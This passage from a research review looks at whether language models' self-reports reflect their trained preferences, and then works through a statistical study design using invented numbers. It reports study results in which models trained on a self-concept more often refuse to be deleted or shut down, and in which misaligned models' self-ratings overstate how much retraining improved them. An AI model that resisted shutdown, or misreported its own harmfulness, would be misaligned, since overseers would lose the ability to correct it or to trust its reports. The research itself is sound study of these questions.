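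Reports can also change more than behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then retrained the models on correct material. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness correlated at 0.79. But retraining the trivia models lowered average self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the behaviour score used the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Even so, anyone relying on the self-ratings would probably have overestimated how well the retraining worked, especially for the smaller models.

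### Whether the preference causes the report

Training might teach a model to choose the risky option and, separately, to call itself risk-seeking. The report would then be accurate without depending on the preference. Morris and Plunkett call this *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), and note that Betley and colleagues had already raised the possibility. Plunkett and colleagues also accept that their training may have produced accurate reports as a side effect.

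In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found clear cases of bypassing with much simpler internal states. They trained models to report the value of a single internal unit at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text, but when they replaced the value while the model was running, the reports often didn't match the new value, particularly for units in later layers. The models had apparently learned to predict the value from other information. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem.

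The experimenter can run a similar check on a trained preference by steering the model's choices from poems towards code after training, then asking what it prefers. If the choices change and the report doesn't, the report probably doesn't depend on the disposition behind the choices. If both change, the steering may still have affected the report directly, so the experimenter needs the control question about another assistant here too.

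Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the model for a shared cause of its choices and reports. In 32 pairs of adapters, they measured which parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. Accurate reports therefore seem to rely more than inaccurate ones on the weights used for choosing. The two groups' scores overlapped, so this measure can't reliably classify a single model.

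### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced another test, called *cross-prediction*, in which a second model is given the same evidence about the first model's behaviour. If the first model still describes itself better than the second model describes it, the first may be using information that the second lacks.

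"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" tests whether models can predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter or whether the model would pick the option that makes more money. Each prediction is checked against the model's answer to the actual prompt in a separate context. Llama 3.1 70B was trained to predict its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was trained on the same kind of data about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the results can't be explained by one model simply being the better predictor.

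Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the predictions had at least partly followed the change.

In the original study, models couldn't predict features of their long replies, such as the main character's name in a story. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would give in to a user's hints. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama.

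Later results are mixed. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models' judgements about language in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) and argue that models predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But the other models came from different families, so similarity could explain that result too.

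A model could also succeed by *self-simulation*, where it internally works out what it would answer and reports the required feature of that answer. Singh and colleagues object that this doesn't require the model to represent its own mental states. That objection matters less for measuring preferences than for a theory of introspection, because if a model works out that it would choose a poem, its report still comes from its stored preference. If the context contains an inserted history, though, the history would also influence the simulated choice.

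Cross-prediction can be adapted as a control for trained preferences. The experimenter trains one copy of a model to make certain choices and a second copy to predict the same choices as someone else's, then asks each to describe the preference. The copies start out identical, so differences between the models are much less of a problem. If both descriptions are equally accurate, the first copy may have learned only a pattern of choices, which it could describe just as well if the choices were someone else's.

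### Training in a self-description

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained models on statements about what the models are, with no examples of preferences or actions. They made five versions of each of five open-weight models, and "I" referred to something different in each version: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues per version explained what counted as the same self and when that self would end. A separate AI model checked that the questions and answers contained no desires, intentions, actions or value judgements.

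In the main test, a maintainer proposed permanently ending one of these five things, for example by deleting every copy of the current weights and using others that worked equally well. In another test, the model ranked what to carry over into a new deployment. The table shows the average change across the five models, in percentage points, relative to the untrained models.

| What "I" referred to | Refused to end it | Ranked it first to keep |
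|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 |
| Running process | +52 | +45 |
| Model family | +27 | +55 |
| Goal | +8 | +46 |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 |

The process and the family couldn't be carried over, so the ranking test used the conversation history and an archive of earlier versions instead. The training didn't make the models more resistant to change in general, since refusals to end the other four things fell in 14 of 20 comparisons.

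A further test suggests that the models were drawing a conclusion from the self-description. The maintainer proposed to shut down the current deployment, delete its parameters and hand its work to a replacement. The models trained to identify with their weights approved 74% of the time if the replacement was an identical deployment, and 18% if it was unrelated. The untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. The gap between 74% and 18% follows from the premise "I am these weights", because the same weights survive in the identical deployment. A fixed aversion to deletion wouldn't produce that gap.

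The split between stored preference and self-inference is less clear when training gives a model a belief about itself from which it can infer a preference. Suppose training teaches a model that it was built from the archive of a poetry magazine, without saying what it likes. It might then choose poems in every fresh context and under every wording, which would meet the definition of a stored preference. But it could be inferring that choice each time from its stored belief about itself. Lehr and colleagues could remove an assigned identity by deleting the system message, but that would not remove a belief stored in the weights.

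The model isn't using its earlier turns as evidence, so this inference isn't contextual self-inference either. An experimenter can test for the inference by changing what the premise implies. If the user says that the archive came from a programming magazine, a preference inferred from the archive should move towards code, while a direct preference for poems should move less. Making the same correction about another assistant's archive would control for the mention of programming.

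Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and they tested the models with hypothetical forced choices, which don't show how the models would act in practice. The models also trained on reasoning they had written to accompany the answers. The check Hao and Ho describe covered only the questions and answers, so some preferences could have entered through the reasoning.

### A trained preference against a contrary history

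None of these experiments gave the model a history that contradicted its training. A combined test would install a preference for poems, insert earlier turns that chose code, and vary the strength of both:

1. Train several copies of a model to prefer poems and several to prefer code, using only examples of choices. Save each copy at several points in training.
2. At each point, measure both the choice between new tasks and the stated preference in fresh contexts.
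3. Insert histories in which the assistant made 1, 4 or 16 choices against its trained preference. Take the text from a copy trained the other way, so that the style is familiar.
4. In separate branches, ask for a new choice and ask what the model prefers.
5. Repeat with neutral histories of the same length, and with the contrary choices credited to another assistant.
6. Give the same histories to an untrained copy.

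The test needs the neutral histories because a preference trained on short conversations may weaken in long ones, whatever they contain. The untrained copy shows what the model would infer from the history without the installed preference.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a starting point for predictions. In its model, each further example in the context adds less evidence than the one before, and steering changes how many examples it takes to change the model's behaviour. Training may act similarly, since Wang, Engels and colleagues found that an adapter can work like a constant steering direction. For n contrary choices, the log-odds of poems would then be roughly

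L = s − c·n^(1−α)

where s grows with training and α sets how quickly additional examples lose influence. With c = 1 and α = 0.5, the model would choose poems this often:

| Strength of training | No history | 1 contrary choice | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (s = 1) | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| Strong (s = 3) | 95% | 88% | 73% | 27% |

The weakly trained model splits evenly after one contrary choice, and the strongly trained model does so after nine. A test that uses only one history length could therefore make the same preference look either firm or easily overturned, depending on the length chosen.

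The stated preference needs its own values of s and c because it may not match the model's choices. If the history shifts the stated preference towards code but the model keeps choosing poetry tasks, the model is describing itself from the transcript, or going along with it, without changing what it favours. If the history shifts the choices but not the stated preference, the model may be copying the pattern of earlier choices. If both shift, the versions that attribute the history to another assistant show how much of the shift depends on who is said to have made the earlier choices.

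Early in training, Atkinson and colleagues' 32B model already chose according to its preference but couldn't report it accurately. Comparing this stage with a later one, when the model can report the preference, would be especially useful. If Bem's condition about weak internal cues applies to models, a contrary history should shift the log-odds of the report more at the earlier stage.

### From trained preferences to ordinary ones

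An assistant's ordinary preferences usually come from much larger and more varied training than a few thousand examples of one kind of choice, and the model may store them in different layers or spread them more widely. Bozoukov and colleagues found that even two trained habits, taking risks and writing insecure code, used almost unrelated directions in the same model.

The training settings can also affect the result. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 configurations on two sizes of Gemma 4. In some runs of the 31B model, both the choices and the reports were accurate. In all the other runs with accurate choices, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or less. A researcher who had tried only one configuration could have concluded either that Gemma reports its preferences well or that it can't report them at all.

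Trained preferences are most useful for checking a method before applying it to ordinary preferences. If a set of questions can't detect a strong preference the experimenter trained in, its failure to find an ordinary preference is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one. If the questions do detect the trained preference, the experimenter should still test them on preferences installed with several training settings, including some that the model acts on but can't report.

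## A complete study worked through with numbers

This study measures how much a model's choice between two everyday options depends on the model's earlier answer. It uses one model, 240 pairs of options and about 48,000 short answers. All the data are invented, but the calculations would be the same with real data.

### Log-odds

If a model picks option A with probability p, the odds of A are p/(1 − p). The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds:

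L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even split gives 0, 85% gives 1.73 and 15% gives −1.73. To convert back, p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Percentages are a poor unit for comparing shifts because the same influence changes them less near 0 or 100. An influence that raises a probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, but adding 0.41 at 95% raises the probability to only 96.6%. Log-odds also suit Bayes' rule, because the log-odds after new evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats text in the context as evidence in this sense. A real model may not follow the rule exactly, so adding and subtracting shifts is an approximation.

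### Items and cells

Each item has two options and two questions about the same preference. When the options are poems and code, for example, the opening question is which the model would rather work on, and the test question is whether it would like its next task to be writing a sonnet or fixing a bug. Option A is the one the model favours in fresh contexts, and option B is the other.

The experimenter should choose the items using one batch of fresh-context answers and measure the baseline with a second batch. Some pairs with a true rate of 75% will score 90% in the first batch by luck. If the experimenter used that batch as the baseline too, the rate would seem to fall in every other condition, even if the inserted text had no effect.

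The model then writes two or three sentences in favour of B for each item, in its usual style. The same sentences appear in three of the five conditions, or *cells*.

| Cell | What comes before the test question |
|---|---|
| No history | Nothing |
| Own turn | The user asks the opening question, and the text for B stands in the model's turn |
| Third party | The user says that someone answered the opening question with this text |
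| User | The user gives the text as their own answer |
| Fresh context afterwards | Nothing, but the experimenter runs this cell last |

In the third-party and user cells, the model's turn contains a neutral "Noted", so these conversations have as many turns as the own-turn one. Every conversation ends with the same test question, which is asked in four wordings and both orders. Five samples of each version give 40 answers per item in each cell.

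### Splitting the shift into parts

Suppose the model chooses A at the following rates. Each percentage is the average log-odds over all the items, converted back.

| Cell | Chooses A (invented) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 85% | 1.73 |
| Third party | 78% | 1.27 |
| User | 70% | 0.85 |
| Own turn | 45% | −0.20 |
| Fresh context afterwards | 85% | 1.73 |

Let s be the baseline lean towards A, g the pull of the text whoever wrote it, u the extra pull when the user holds the view, and a the extra pull when the text is the model's own. All three pulls are towards B, so the log-odds of A are

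- s with no history
- s − g after the third party's text
- s − g − u after the user's text
- s − g − a after the model's own turn

Subtracting the unrounded cell values from one another gives g = 0.47, u = 0.42 and a = 1.47. Authorship therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total shift of 1.94.

Without a third-party cell, the experimenter would have to compare the model's own turn with the user's text. That difference is 0.85 − (−0.20) = 1.05, which measures a − u rather than a. The model also complies somewhat with the user's text, so using that text as the control understates the authorship effect by 0.42. An experimenter with only the no-history and own-turn cells would overstate the effect by attributing the whole 1.94 to authorship.

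The third-party cell isn't perfectly neutral either. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new information that made a hypothesis more or less likely, introduced either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the hearsay version moved the models' probability estimates less, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. In several configurations, it also made shifts in the wrong direction more common. If the model in this study discounts an anonymous speaker by 0.2, the true value of g is 0.67 and a is only 1.27. A sixth cell that presents the text without a speaker would measure this discount.

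g may also include some deference. *Authority Bias in Language Models* found signs of a shared internal component behind deferring to a source and agreeing with a user, along with a smaller component specific to the speaker. So 0.47 is the effect of the words when somebody reports them, and u is only the additional effect of that person being the user.

The estimate of a combines the effects of authorship and placement, because only the model's own text appears in the assistant's turn. The label version described earlier would separate the two effects, because it puts both texts in assistant turns.

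### Two other patterns

The next table shows two more invented results, from other models.

| | General context effect | Strong stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 85% (1.73) | 98% (3.89) |
| Third party | 48% (−0.08) | 97% (3.48) |
| User | 46% (−0.16) | 97% (3.48) |
| Own turn | 45% (−0.20) | 96% (3.18) |
| g | 1.81 | 0.42 |
| u | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The first of these models starts at 85% and falls to 45% after its own turn, as in the main example. A study with only those two cells couldn't distinguish the models. But here a stranger's words produce nearly the whole drop, so the model is mostly following the text and shows little sign of drawing conclusions about itself.

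The other model keeps choosing A whatever the history contains. This suggests a strong stored preference, but the high percentages alone do not rule out a large authorship effect. If g and a were as large as in the main example, this model would still choose A 88% of the time after its own turn.

Sampling is also inefficient this close to 100%. An item with a true rate of 97% gives 40 As out of 40 about 30% of the time, and the log-odds of 40 out of 40 are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, which gives ln(40.5/0.5) = 4.39. Using token probabilities, where available, avoids the problem.

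### Why the baseline is not purely stored

The no-history cell still contains a question, two options in some order, and perhaps a system message. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) warns that models fill in unstated background from small cues. For example, a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may respond as if competitors' prices have risen too.

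Wang and Koch reworded a sample of their moral dilemmas in two ways. The most probable answer was the same for the original and both rewordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. The models still ranked the dilemmas in much the same order, with correlations of at least 0.87.

So s is the sum of a part that stays the same across prompts and a part that depends on the prompt. Suppose the four wordings of the test question give average log-odds of 1.1, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3. Their mean is 1.73, but the rates for individual wordings range from 75% to 91%.

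This matters less for g, u and a. Every cell ends with the same test questions, so any effect of their wording on the baseline cancels in the subtractions, unless the wording also changes how the model uses the history. The wording matters a great deal for the model that chose A 98% of the time, because the conclusion about that model is about s itself.

### Fixing the predictions first

The experimenter should register the predictions, the exclusions and the sample size before collecting the main data. Jhang did this, fixing the hypotheses, the smallest effects that would count and the rules for missing data before the formal runs. For this study, suppose the smallest authorship effect worth detecting is 0.5. The registered rules might be:

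- If the 95% interval for a lies entirely above 0.5, the result favours self-inference over a general context effect.
- If the interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5, any authorship effect is too small to matter here.
- Otherwise the study hasn't settled the question.

With 240 items and the variation assumed below, the interval for *a* runs from about 1.3 to 1.7 in the main example and from about −0.1 to 0.3 for the model that mostly followed the text. For the model with the strong preference, it runs from about 0.05 to 0.54. This narrowly fails the second rule, so even a study this size can't exclude an authorship effect of 0.5 in that model.

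Lin recommends naming one or a few primary comparisons in advance, correcting for multiple tests among them, and labelling everything else exploratory. In this study, *a* would be the only primary result.

The plan should also specify when data collection will stop. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a coding agent of its last finding helped it solve more tasks. In the first 48 pairs of runs, the reminder raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points. In the next 50, it lowered the rate by 10.0 points, and the difference across all 98 pairs was −1.0 points. Someone who stopped after the first batch could have reported a promising gain.

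The fresh context afterwards is a check on the statistics as well as the system. If nothing carries over, its true difference from the no-history cell is zero, and with this many answers the two should agree to within about 0.1. A larger gap means either that something changed between the two cells or that the answers vary more than the analysis assumes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model.

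### Items are the unit of analysis

The model gives 9,600 answers in each cell, but they aren't 9,600 independent pieces of evidence. Forty answers about poems and code mostly show what the model does with poems and code. The experimenter should therefore calculate a separately for each item, as its log-odds in the third-party cell minus its log-odds in the own-turn cell, and then average the 240 values. The standard error is

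SE = SD(aᵢ) / √n

where aᵢ is the value for item i and n is the number of items. Taking the difference within each item also removes the variation in baseline leans.

Suppose instead that a researcher has only eight items with 40 answers each, and treats the 320 answers in each cell as independent. At rates of 78% and 45%, the researcher would calculate a standard error of 0.18 for *a*. If the true authorship effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 1.5, the real standard error is 0.56. An estimate of 0.5 would look highly significant even though it is less than one real standard error from zero.

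Real evaluations can have errors of this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the two calculations on tests that group related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. The size of the correction depends on how closely the answers within a group agree, so a reader can't guess it from the number of answers.

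When a published study gives only the number of answers, a rough correction is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 12.7, so 9,600 answers estimate the average of one cell about as precisely as 756 independent answers would.

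The choice of statistical model can also change a conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested in two ways whether rewording an inserted answer made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to revert. When they adjusted the standard errors for repeated items, the estimated effect was 0.47 in log-odds (p = 0.010). When they also gave each item its own baseline, the estimate was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.18. They relied on the second analysis because items differed greatly in how often the model reverted.

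That kind of model can fail too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which the software estimated the variation between groups as zero and ignored the grouping without warning. Averaging the differences item by item is a simple check on either method.

The results describe one version of one model, no matter how many items the study includes. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only.

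### How many items

Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two sets of scores on the same questions. Applied to log-odds, the number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + v₁/K + v₂/K) / δ²

The first bracket corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. δ is the smallest effect of interest, ω is the standard deviation of the true effect between items, and K is the number of answers per item in each cell. The sampling variance of one answer, v, is roughly 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5.8 at 78% and 4.0 at 45%. With δ = 0.5 and ω = 1.5, the formula gives:

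| Answers per item in each cell | Items needed | Total answers in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 1,020 |
| 40 | 79 | 3,160 |
| Token probabilities | 71 | – |

Quadrupling the answers per item saves only 23 items and triples the total number of answers. If new items are easy to write, using more items and fewer repeats is better. The calculation is rough, especially for items near 0% or 100%, and ω has to be estimated from a pilot study.

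Miller shows that lowering the temperature can replace random variation within each question with larger differences between questions, so it is not a way to get by with fewer answers. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise choose an option 55% of the time chooses it every time, as does a model that would otherwise choose it 95% of the time.

### Results by strength of preference

Seventy-nine items would be enough to estimate the average authorship effect. This study has 240 because it also tests whether the effect is larger for weak preferences, as Bem's theory predicts. The experimenter uses the first batch of answers to sort the items by preference strength into three groups of 80.

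| Baseline preference | No history | Third party | Own turn | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 65% | 53% | 15% | 1.9 |
| Medium | 85% | 77% | 43% | 1.5 |
| Firm | 95% | 92% | 81% | 1.0 |

The difference in *a* between weak and firm preferences is 0.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.4. That would support Bem's condition about weak internal cues. With 80 items in each group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7, so a smaller one could easily go unnoticed.

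Percentages would have made this comparison misleading. If a were 1.47 in every group, moving the text from the third party to the model's own turn would still lower the rate by 32 points for weak preferences and 19 points for firm ones. A reader could mistake that difference for evidence that models rely more on their own turns when their preferences are weak.

### A checklist for published studies

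A study deserves less weight if the researchers:

- measured no baseline in fresh contexts, or used only one wording or one order
- chose the items and measured the baseline with the same answers
- compared the model's own turn only with an empty history, or only with the user's words
- changed the text's wording, length or stated reliability along with its author
- inserted text in a style the model would not normally use
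- asked a final question that the model could answer by repeating the inserted words
- left hidden reasoning, memory notes or a summary of the real answer in the context
- took a return to baseline in a new conversation as a sign of a firm preference
- calculated standard errors from the number of answers instead of the number of items
- compared shifts in percentage points between items with different baselines
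- dropped the conversations in which the model disputed the inserted text
- reported a non-significant difference as no effect, without giving an interval
- chose the hypotheses, exclusions or stopping point after seeing the data
- tested one version of one model and drew conclusions about language models in general
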